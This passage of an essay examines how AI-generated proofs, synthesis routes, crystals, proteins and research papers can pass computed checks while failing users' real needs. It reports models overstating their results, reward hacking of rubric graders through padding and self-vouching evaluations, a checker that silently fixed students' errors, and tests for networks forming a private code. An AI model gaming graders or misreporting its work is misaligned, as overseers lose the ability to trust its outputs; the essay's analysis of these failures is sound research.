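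Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of the declaration. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, accepts that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem, starting with cubes. He probably began by listing the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on:

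| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

He discovered that if you start with $n$th powers, you eventually get a constant row of $n!$, which is 6 for cubes. He hadn't proved the theorem, but playing with difference tables helped him understand polynomials much better when he later studied them at school.

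Gowers objects to calling understanding the primary goal. In his view, mathematicians are spread along a spectrum. At one end are people who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, and at the other are people who mainly want understanding and value problems as a means. He thinks this variety has been good for mathematics so far, and he doesn't want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. (Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.)

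Until recently the dispute hardly mattered in practice, because problem-solvers needed to understand a subject to solve the next problem in it, and people who wanted understanding needed hard problems to test it. Both would have given a student much the same advice. Machines that solve problems without any human understanding the subject remove the problem-solver's reason to understand it. Problem-solvers who want to know the answers should be delighted, but those who want to find the answers themselves have lost something, even if every machine proof is beautifully written.

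Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote the other response on Proofs and Prompts. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. They routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. If it takes many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, this may even be useful, because they will have to decide what is worth understanding.

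Some work in the philosophy of mathematics supports this. Avigad (2023), in *Varieties of Mathematical Understanding*, distinguishes conceptual understanding from the computational kind that people get from working with computers. His 2026 essay goes further and treats understanding as a set of abilities, which one can study in a student, a community or a neural network. On that view, Claude would understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to the extent that it could, for example, adapt the method to other L-functions. That would satisfy a user who wants theorems about those functions, but not one who wants to understand the theorems personally.

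The village Nguyen describes would also need many mathematicians. At five people per result, as with the unit distance disproof, OpenAI's October release alone would occupy about 1,900. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, estimates that the entire academic research community in the United States is roughly 8,000 people. Some people could work on several results, and AI systems could help, but there is no historical example of a community interpreting new mathematics at anything like this rate.

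### What the profession rewarded

If mathematicians wanted understanding all along, it is fair to ask why they rewarded output instead. Doğan points out that universities judged people by their publication lists and journals competed for results. He writes that it would be strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently.

Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, challenges the medallists' claim that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care". Pachter, a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, agrees that the companies' goals differ from the medallists' stated goals, but thinks the profession's own goals do too. Several of his examples are people who helped build the theory behind the Navier–Stokes problem or neighbouring fields. Antisemitism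 kept Juliusz Schauder out of university posts in Poland. After the Nazis came to power, he asked mathematicians abroad for help, many of them declined, and the Germans murdered him. Karen Uhlenbeck, later the first woman to win the Abel Prize, heard after finishing her doctorate that people did not hire women.

These cases are strong evidence against the medallists' description of the profession, but they don't show that the profession had the wrong ideal. Pachter's anger makes most sense if nurturing people and ideas matters. His argument is best read as a warning that protecting the existing institutions is not the same as protecting what they were meant to achieve. Litt similarly distinguishes the institutions of academic mathematics from its values.

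In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Oxford professor András Juhász distinguishes expanding public knowledge from protecting a familiar way of working. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI, but who insist that what really matters is the understanding they gain from years of experiments. He argues that if mathematicians want to keep AI away from certain problems, either those problems have no value to the public or the mathematicians are withholding something valuable.

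This is a strong argument against a ban, which some mathematicians have proposed but the 25 medallists did not request. It is a weaker defence of unreadable proofs. A cure works whether or not anyone understands it, but much of the public value of a theorem in pure mathematics comes from what people can do with the ideas behind it. Juhász himself assumes that the AI system produces a human-readable proof, so that others can study and generalise its techniques. The Riemann proof came out four weeks later with no human-readable version.

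Juhász also observes that people started calling famous problems mere proxies once AI began to solve them. The timing does look convenient, but Thurston made essentially the same argument in 1994, when he complained that the emphasis on credit for theorems was holding mathematics back. In 2026, ignoring the argument began to have serious consequences.

### Whose need a proof has to meet

Much of the disagreement disappears once you ask who will use the proof. Engineers are the easiest case. Bessis thinks it would be entirely rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations that govern the plasma in a fusion reactor, even if nobody understood the solution for another century. He wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis. Nguyen's comparison with satellite navigation, which made the skill of finding longitude unnecessary, also fits engineers well, because sailors want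 to know where the ship is and few ever wanted to calculate longitude for its own sake.

Researchers need different things from a proof at different times. Thurston emphasized understanding, but he acknowledged that people sometimes want a result only to quote and rely on it. A number theorist might cite the Riemann hypothesis without caring how the proof works, and later need the proof's central idea to attack Artin's conjecture. The proof fully meets the first need but, for now, hardly meets the second.

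Students need practice more than answers, but they may not need unsolved problems. When the young Gowers set out to prove Fermat's last theorem for cubes, he didn't know that Euler had proved it more than 200 years earlier. This didn't reduce what Gowers learned. A machine proof therefore does little direct harm to a learner who doesn't look at it. It can do more harm to doctoral students, whose careers depend on publishing something new, but universities chose that requirement and could change it.

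Funders, and the public behind them, have several needs. Braverman says the practical case for mathematics used to be that society needed trained people to build complex systems. He now expects society to need them to stay in charge of systems that machines build, which is impossible if everyone defers to automated output. If he is right, funders are paying partly for people who can think mathematically, and a verified proof that nobody reads does nothing to produce them. But Braverman, as a mathematician, has a stake in this argument for funding, and it doesn't show how many such people are needed or that research on famous conjectures is the best way to train them.

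### Whether understanding was only a by-product of checking

In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans suggests that understanding may have been a pleasant side effect of having to read proofs to check them, and that people may give it up without much regret now that software does the checking. He compares this to library browsing, and remembers going to the university library for one book and finding a more useful one beside it. People treasured these discoveries, but they stopped visiting the shelves once they could find things online.

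Mathematicians often keep working on a theorem after they are sure of it, which they would not do if proofs served only to establish truth. Avigad notes that Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof of one theorem about factorisation, and that mathematicians kept reworking Dirichlet's theorem on primes for 90 years after he first published a proof. DeMillo and Lipton cite the prime number theorem, which Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg proved again by elementary methods half a century after the first proofs. The profession honoured the new proof highly, although mathematicians already knew the theorem was true.

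The controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem is harder to interpret. Klowden and Tao attribute it to the difficulty of checking the proof by hand. Thurston thought people had little real doubt about the proof and simply wanted to understand it. If people mainly want assurance that a proof is correct, complaints should stop once software has checked it thoroughly. Complaints about the Riemann proof continued after it passed every check, and most were about understanding, which favours Thurston's explanation.

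Many mathematicians did want understanding for its own sake, but they seldom had to work for it separately. Authors needed it to find a proof and referees needed some of it to approve one, so much of it came with the theorem. Second proofs of known theorems also came disproportionately from people with secure jobs, or concerned problems famous enough that a new proof would earn credit. For an ordinary result that Lean has already certified, someone now has to decide that an explanation is worth several months of a mathematician's time.

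## Scientific results that pass a computed test and fail in practice

A theorem that passes a proof assistant is at least true. Chemists and materials scientists often have to rely on a weaker check, because a program that tests a proposed molecule or crystal examines only a model of it. If the model is wrong, a bad proposal can pass, and nobody finds out until someone tries it in a laboratory.

### Synthesis routes that exist only on paper

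Chemists usually plan the synthesis of a molecule backwards. They ask which simpler molecules could react to form it, repeat the question for each of those, and stop when they can buy everything that remains. Retrosynthesis programs automate this. A trained model proposes reactions that could have produced a given molecule, and a search program applies the model repeatedly, counting the target molecule as solved once every branch ends in a compound from a supplier's catalogue. *RetroPlanner* (2026), for example, defines its success rate as the share of targets with at least one route whose starting compounds are all in a supplier's stock.

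The search has to handle molecules and reactions differently because a molecule needs only one reaction that makes it, while a reaction needs all of its ingredients. In the planner that Shi and Zhuo (2026) study in *Verification-Guided Retrosynthesis*, a reaction to which the model gives probability $p$ has a penalty of $-\log p$. Adding penalties along a route is then the same as multiplying probabilities, and the planner explores the options with the lowest penalties first. But $p$ only measures how strongly the model favours a reaction, and a reaction with a high $p$ may still fail in a flask.

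Suppose a chemist wants to make metacetamol, a close relative of the painkiller paracetamol. Both molecules are a benzene ring with the same two groups attached, at positions 1 and 3 in metacetamol and at positions 1 and 4 in paracetamol. A planner might work backwards like this:

1. Metacetamol comes from 3-aminophenol and acetic anhydride.
2. 3-aminophenol comes from 3-nitrophenol and hydrogen.
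3. 3-nitrophenol comes from phenol and nitric acid.

If the catalogue has phenol, nitric acid, hydrogen and acetic anhydride, the planner counts metacetamol as solved. In the laboratory, the chemist starts with the last reaction on the list. It fails because nitric acid attacks phenol almost entirely at positions 2 and 4, which leaves hardly any 3-nitrophenol in the flask. The other two reactions work, but on the wrong material, so the chemist ends up with paracetamol and another isomer of metacetamol. A better planner would reject that first reaction and look for another source of 3-nitrophenol, such as 3-nitroaniline, which already has its nitro group in the right place.

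Shi and Zhuo estimated how often planners make such mistakes. Their planner found a complete route for 172 of 190 benchmark targets (90.5%). They then checked each step with a second model, which predicts five possible products from the step's starting molecules. A step passes if the intended product is among them. Only 58 targets (30.5%) had a first route in which every step passed. The number rose to 97 when the planner kept searching and the researchers checked each new complete route. It reached 119 when they fed the results back into the search, removing rejected reactions and prioritizing accepted ones.

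The forward model makes mistakes too. On 1,000 reactions that experts had labelled, it had a balanced accuracy of 77.1%, which is the average of the share of good reactions it accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects. If both shares were 77% and the errors were independent, a three-step route would pass 46% of the time if every reaction was good and 14% of the time if one was bad. So the 30.5% can't be read as the share of routes that would work, which could be higher or lower. The comparison also ignores the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, so it can't distinguish mirror-image molecules, which may act very differently in the body.

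A search that uses a check can also learn to exploit the check's errors. Shi and Zhuo tested for this with 251 targets for which the planner had found a route that one forward model accepted. They ran these routes through a different model, which accepted 181 of them (72%), compared with 117 of the routes that the planner had first found for the same targets. The feedback therefore also increased acceptance by a model that had no part in choosing the routes, but that model still rejected more than a quarter of them.

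Chemists' judgement is another standard. *FREA* (2026), a set of reactions labelled by experts, distinguishes four meanings of a "feasible" reaction: a database records it, a forward model can recover it, similar reactions have precedents, or someone can carry it out in a laboratory. The experts judged whether each proposed reaction was valid as a planning step. They could accept one that left out a routine ingredient, since a chemist would know to add it. Laboratory success also requires suitable conditions and an acceptable yield, so a reaction that failed in an experiment may still be labelled feasible.

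Older benchmarks no longer separate good synthesis planners from better ones, so *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) used harder targets. Its system returned complete routes for 63.9% of them, compared with 13.8% for a standard planner with a very large search budget. The paper calls a chemist's approval of a route on paper "a hypothetical evaluation, not a result". Nobody had reported a full synthesis of any of these targets, so the published routes are predictions that later laboratory work can confirm or refute. *Solvent* (2026), which describes a planner built on a language model, warns that a route may not work even if it passes the planner's checks and ends in purchasable compounds.

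### Crystals that are stable in a simulation

The usual computed test for a new crystal is stability. A program estimates the crystal's energy and compares it with the lowest energy the same atoms could have as a mixture of other compounds. If the best mixture has an energy of −50 millielectronvolts per atom, a candidate at −60 counts as stable because breaking up would take energy, while one at −40 should tend to break up. Materials scientists call the boundary formed by these lowest-energy mixtures the convex hull.

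The verdict depends on which alternatives are in the database. If someone adds a compound that lowers the best mixture to −65, the candidate at −60 no longer counts as stable. A favourable verdict also doesn't mean that anyone has made the compound. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many computationally stable compounds still exist only as predictions.

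The best-known use of this test is GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the system had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and singled out 380,000 as the most stable. The accompanying paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, puts the number of computationally stable materials found by earlier methods at about 48,000. Google DeepMind added that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the new structures. This shows that some of the predictions were right, but not how many attempts had failed.

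Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, asked whether the predicted compounds were credible, new and useful. More than 18,000 of them contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are available only in tiny quantities, and another 23,529 contained other highly radioactive elements, together about 11% of the list. Cheetham and Seshadri also matched each of ten randomly drawn entries to a structure type already in a database of known crystals.

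Many entries looked new only because the simulation had put similar atoms in separate, regular positions. One predicted crystal keeps terbium and samarium apart, although the two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. The simulation effectively models crystals at absolute zero, where such an arrangement can have the lowest energy. In a hot furnace, similar atoms usually mix at random, because there are far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. The furnace would therefore produce a blend with a known structure.

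Cheetham and Seshadri argued that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, which nobody had shown for the compounds on the list. They still thought the method produced credible overall compositions, and expected some of the compounds to be new. They based their criticism on reading the database and did not try to make any of the compounds in it.

In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) started with 4.4 million structures from the GNoME, Materials Project and Alexandria databases, used a model to pick out those that looked easiest to make, and tried to make 24 of them. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles. Of the 16 that the researchers could examine, seven contained the target, but most of these seven targets turned out not to be new. One target came from GNoME, and the researchers found an earlier paper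 that reported its synthesis but did not include a structure file.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds listed as stable or nearly stable in at least one of three databases: Materials Project, Alexandria and OQMD. The compounds were chosen from these databases, so the study does not directly test GNoME. The researchers melted the elements together in an electric arc, then heated some samples for a week at 1,000 °C, and used X-rays to see what had formed.

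| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered solid | 1 |
| A mixture of several substances | 11 |
| Something the researchers could not identify | 4 |

Other researchers had already reported three of the eight ordered compounds. By the strictest count, three of the 34 attempts produced an ordered compound at a previously unreported composition. One would expect the ten disordered versions from Cheetham and Seshadri's argument, although X-rays could not rule out the predicted order in three of them.

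These figures aren't a general success rate, because results depend so much on how researchers choose their targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 15 of 16 attempted compounds formed as predicted. Its researchers had chosen targets with a large computed margin of stability from one well-understood family of compounds. Another group tried 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none of them.

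More computation can also help. Eleven of the 34 targets lay below OQMD's hull, had a low predicted chance of disorder and showed no instability in a simulation of their vibrations. Eight of these 11 formed an ordered compound, and none of the other 23 did. However, Di Gianluca and colleagues appear to have identified this combination of criteria after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new compounds.

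Laboratory results also need interpretation. Iron and cobalt are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the researchers could not tell whether the atoms in two of their samples had the predicted order. A larger dispute concerned an automated laboratory originally credited with making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Critics examined the same X-ray data and concluded that none were new. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

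### What a protein has to do besides bind

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins that attach to chosen target molecules. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). About nine in ten failed, even though specialised biology models had helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

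That rate is good enough for a researcher who needs one binding protein as a starting point. If each design had an independent 11% chance, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time. But the chance varies by target, so a difficult one might need a much larger batch.

Binding matters because most drugs work by attaching to something in the body, but it comes in degrees. Biochemists describe its strength with a dissociation constant $K_d$. If the designed protein is present at concentration $c$, the share of target molecules with a copy attached is

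$$\frac{c}{c+K_d}.$$

A sensitive test could detect binding by both a protein with a $K_d$ of 1 nanomolar and one with a $K_d$ of 1,000 nanomolar, but at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, the first occupies about 91% of its targets and the second about 1%.

Even a protein that binds tightly may not work as a medicine. It has to bind where it changes what the target does, without binding to too many other things. It also has to last long enough in the body to reach the right tissue without provoking a dangerous immune reaction, and a manufacturer has to be able to produce it reliably. Then clinical trials have to show that patients benefit enough to justify the side effects. A binding test measures one early requirement directly, but it is still a proxy for what a patient needs.

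Computed scores are further removed from the patient. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier protein model, calls computer evaluations of such models "often of limited value", because better scores may not make the proteins more useful in the real world.

### Research agents that could do the engineering

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this problem also arises in AI research, where experiments already run on computers. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote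 the two unpublished papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

The agents did all of the engineering, though nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

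The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They started with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

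The agents could also consult automated reviewers. The most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, but their own reviewing program never accepted any version. When it criticised a study's design, the agents usually narrowed their claims or added caveats instead of designing a better study. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their papers could therefore become more honest without getting closer to an answer.

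Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all of the same failures in a second test on one of the questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study for general readers, contrasts the study with benchmarks, which mostly cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. A high benchmark score would have been little evidence of the judgement that was missing from these papers.

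Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

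In this case the number was more trustworthy than the written description. Training a model and measuring how much it improves is a real experiment, even though it runs on a computer. A computed test can therefore directly measure what a user cares about, but some tests measure only a model of it, so users need to check which kind they have.

### Forecasts that the storm itself grades

Hurricane forecasting is close to the ideal case. A user wants to know where a storm will go, and after a few days everyone can see where it went. The US National Hurricane Center measures a forecast's track error as the distance between the predicted position of the storm's centre and its position in the record that the center compiles afterwards. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, also explain how the center allows for some storms being easier to predict than others.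 It compares each forecast with a simple baseline that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. If the baseline's error is $e_b$ and the forecast's error is $e_f$, the forecast's skill is

$$100\times\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b}.$$

If the baseline misses by 200 nautical miles and the forecast by 60, the forecast's skill is 70%.

In the 2025 Atlantic season, the center's official forecasts missed by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. Google DeepMind's AI model was slightly more accurate at 12 to 72 hours. The Miami television station Local 10 reports in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that by early September 2026 the model was ahead of every other publicly available forecast for storm tracks in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. Google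 DeepMind (2026) says that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

These results are hard to fake because forecasters have to commit to a prediction before the storm moves, and the prediction can't affect the storm's path. Developers can still fit a model too closely to past storms, but that will show in the next season's forecasts. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2025 as a season of experimentation that the center began with thorough verification of the AI models.

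Track error measures only how well a forecast predicts a storm's path, but a town deciding whether to evacuate also needs to know how strong the storm will be. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes an AI model from the European weather centre that predicted tracks better than the centre's conventional model in 2025 but showed essentially no skill at predicting storm strength. The recorded track is also a smoothed estimate, which can differ from a storm's actual position by five to ten miles or more. That difference matters little for a five-day forecast but is a substantial part of the typical error in a 12-hour forecast.

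### What it costs to observe the outcome

Forecasters get their observations almost free because weather agencies would track the storms anyway. In other fields, each observation takes extra money and time. Even at the fast pace of Prein and colleagues, who completed 24 attempts in three days, a single laboratory would need about 130 years to try GNoME's 380,000 most stable predictions. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, partly because a thorough review of each result takes an expert days. Fully testing a medicine takes years of trials.

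Training and large searches need far more test results than this, so developers use a computed check to discard most candidates and test only the rest in the laboratory. Even a good check can leave a shortlist in which most candidates don't work. Suppose one candidate in a thousand works, and the check accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. From a million candidates, it will accept 900 good ones and 49,950 bad ones. Fewer than 2% of the accepted candidates work, so the laboratory must test about 57 on average to find one that does. If the check accepted only 0.5% of the bad candidates, the average would fall to about seven.

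The same arithmetic explains why a check can look worse when it is given more candidates. Several of an expert's 20 suggestions may be good, but if a program adds a million speculative ones, a smaller share of the candidates will work. Each accepted candidate is then less likely to succeed, even though the check's error rates haven't changed.

Laboratory tests are expensive, and a failed one is often harder to interpret than a failed software test. If a compound doesn't form, the chemist may have used the wrong temperature or method. Prein and colleagues note that some of their failed targets might form under other conditions. To train their model, they had to treat compounds with no record of synthesis as unmakeable, although nobody may have tried to make some of them.

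The people who publish predictions often leave these experiments to others. A company can announce hundreds of thousands of stable crystals after a computed test, while other laboratories spend their own time and materials finding out which ones form. A chemist may spend a week at the furnace before finding that a computed prediction was wrong.

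## Ways to bring the objective closer to the need

Laboratory experiments are too slow to use during training, and they can't show that a formal statement has the wrong meaning or that a proof doesn't help its reader. Most proposed remedies therefore change something earlier, such as the statement, the reward or the original request. Many add another check, which a model or an author may learn to pass without meeting the need behind it.

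### Auditing the statement

Every continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three Lean versions of this theorem. The correct one states that some $x$ in the set satisfies $f(y)\le f(x)$ for every $y$. Another omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the statement false and therefore unprovable. A third swaps the quantifiers, stating that for every $y$ there is some $x$ with $f(y)\le f(x)$. This is trivially true because $x$ can equal $y$, so Lean would accept a proof of it.

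The obvious remedy is for an independent expert to read the statement and its definitions. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* shows why this is difficult, using a release of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The statement files were short, but they introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's. One result was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups and the algebras built from them. Checking its statement requires a specialist in these algebras who also reads Lean fluently. Such a person could read the 223 lines in an afternoon, but checking the 22 unfamiliar definitions could take days. Four weeks after the release, mathematicians were still arguing about whether the result was correct. OpenAI's records listed the review as done by AI agents.

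The paper offers auditors a checklist of six kinds of mismatch, including misplaced quantifiers, custom definitions and statements that cover too few objects. In one example from Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture, a bound on density contained a constant that could differ between packings, but the intended claim needed a single constant for all of them. The paper also recommends that journals require a named auditor for each formal statement, and that institutions credit and, if possible, pay for the auditing. Naming auditors gives them a reason to be careful, although authors could still look for a lenient one.

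Because experts are scarce, developers have tried to automate part of the audit. In a round-trip check, a model translates the prose into Lean, translates the Lean back into prose, and then translates the new prose into Lean. A program tests whether the two Lean statements are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a mismatch to find and repair the faulty translation, but treats agreement as necessary, not sufficient, for a faithful one.

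Translating a formal statement back into English and formalising it again can miss an error. For example, a model formalising Fermat's last theorem might translate "natural numbers" into Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Translating back gives "natural numbers" again, and formalising that gives the same Lean. The two formal statements agree, but both are false. A human reader would have a better chance of noticing the error if the back-translation had to spell out its conventions, for example by writing "natural numbers, including 0".

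Another approach is to ask language models whether the Lean matches the prose. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested this on 227 university-level statements. One AI agent produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of them, but two judge models accepted only 57.7%. People who reviewed the rejections confirmed that about four fifths of this gap came from real translation errors.

The judges did much worse with newer translators. Other AI models reviewed the judges' rejections of translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and classified only 4 of 54 as translation errors. One of the judges, GPT-5.2, was older than both translators and mostly rejected good work. The review covered only rejections, so it doesn't show how many bad translations the judges accepted.

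A model asked for one overall verdict may also let a good feature compensate for a bad one. *FaithSieve* (2026) has the model score several aspects separately, such as whether the objects are the same and whether each implication runs in the right direction. A statement passes only if its total score and every critical score are high enough.

Sometimes the translator hides a mistake by fixing it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In one common kind of error, a student had omitted a matrix transpose, so the dimensions didn't match and Lean wouldn't compile the step. The system had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning, but it kept revising the Lean until it compiled, which corrected the mistake. Researchers often welcome such repairs, but this student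 needed to be told about the mistake.

### Registries of formal statements

A registry gives readers one place to find a theorem's exact statement and the results of its checks. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a registry of that name. He serves on its advisory board. Each submission contains a short Lean file stating the theorem, a proof of any length, and a description in ordinary language. A program checks that the proof establishes exactly the theorem in the short file. A language model then judges whether the description appears to match the Lean statement.

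Palomar caps the statement file at 1,000 lines, restricts which libraries it may import, and requires an explanation of every definition the statement needs. These rules make an audit easier but still let authors write their own definitions. The registry covers three of Buzzard's four questions mechanically and leaves the fourth, whether the formal statement matches the informal one, to the reviewing language model and later readers. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes the review's comments with each entry, so readers can check for doubts the model raised.

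gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, describes VibeRegistry, an earlier registry that also checks proofs against separately stated statements. Lean Pool maintains the projects it accepts, while Palomar records a fixed version of code kept elsewhere. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, in *VEIL*, published a document to help people compare the Lean statements for a single paper with the originals. AI wrote most of that formalisation, and the document warns that people must still audit the match.

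An author would struggle to fool the mechanical part of Palomar's check, but the language model's verdict may vary between runs. Suppose it wrongly accepts a misleading description 5% of the time. If each attempt were independent, someone who submitted 20 slightly different versions would get at least one accepted about 64% of the time. Publishing the failed attempts would discourage this, but it wouldn't stop an author from registering a modest theorem with an accurate description and then overstating it in the press release.

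### Rewarding good writing

Even when the statement is correct, people may not be able to follow the proof. To reward clear reasoning and exposition, a developer can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total is the reward. A rubric for proofs might give points for stating the main idea before the details and for explaining the hardest step.

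Training a model against a rubric can raise its score without making its answers better. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the rubric's grader preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise and less accurate.

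About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular medical fact. A longer answer has more chances to include them. A model could meet even a safety criterion by adding a stock sentence telling the user to see a doctor. It could game the proof rubric in the same way by writing "the key step is Lemma 4" in every proof, regardless of which lemma was hard.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

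$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The bias might favour long answers, flattery, or answers that vouch for their own correctness. Asking the judge several times and averaging the scores reduces $\varepsilon$ but leaves $B$ unchanged. Training can then raise the score by increasing $B$. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models wrote long evaluations of their own work that fooled the grader. The researchers responded by adding criteria against such tricks.

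A defence that takes fewer resources is to change which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly drops some criteria at each training step and scores all answers to the same prompt on the rest. The researchers trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, then graded them with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's scores improved by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and the two judges' scores moved closer together.

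These gains are modest, and dropout probably can't produce much larger ones, because if every criterion is equally likely to be dropped, each keeps roughly the same share of the reward over a long training run. Dropout can make the reward for a trick less reliable, but it can't correct a bad criterion or add a missing one. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training starts, which addresses bad criteria more directly.

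The closest evidence on mathematical proofs comes from DeepSeek's work, where rewarding accurate criticism improved the grader's analyses, and from prover-verifier training, which rewarded solutions that a small model could check. Neither the rubric-dropout results nor Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment involved proofs. A developer who wants readable proofs should probably still have people try to use some of them, since a language model may rate a proof as clear when a student would not.

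### Turning an explanation back into a proof

A reader should be able to recover the facts from an accurate explanation. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses this idea to test explanations of certificates. These certificates are machine-readable records of what a program has proved about a financial workflow, such as a path by which a customer's application can reach approval.

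Suppose a certificate lists the path from identity check to sanctions screening to approval. One neural network describes the certificate in English. Another network reads only the description and reconstructs the certificate, and a program compares the reconstruction with the original. If the description included a collateral check that the certificate doesn't list, the reconstruction would probably include it too, and the program would report an error.

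The system passed this test on 90.0% of 420 certificates, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general-purpose language models, but the comparison was unequal. With a single way of generating text, the small networks passed only 61.7% of the time. To reach 90.0%, Rodriguez and colleagues chose among 37 ways of generating text. For the harder kinds of certificate, they chose separately for each example, using the comparison program's own measure of coverage. They ran no such search for the language models, considering it too slow and expensive for practical use.

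The two networks could also develop a private code, with one writing misleading English that the other could decode. Rodriguez and colleagues tested for this by altering the descriptions before reconstruction. Shuffling the words cut the pass rate from 61.7% to 6.2%, and replacing the content with random words cut it to zero.

This shows that the second network used the words, but not that it gave them their ordinary meanings. If both networks used "approved" to mean "rejected", shuffling would break that code too. Better evidence is that the second network correctly decoded 96.4% of the reference descriptions, which were written from templates by people who know the field. It must therefore have learned something close to the ordinary meanings. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude subtler forms of cooperation, and they have not yet run a formal study with human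 readers.

The pass rate also measures only whether a description contains errors. An accurate description of three steps in a ten-step path would pass, though a separate coverage score would reveal the omission. But high coverage isn't obviously desirable for a long proof. A line-by-line English version of the Riemann proof could preserve every step and still be useless to a reader, and a good ten-page explanation would have to leave most steps out. If a powerful model could rebuild the proof from those ten pages, it might have supplied the missing ideas itself.

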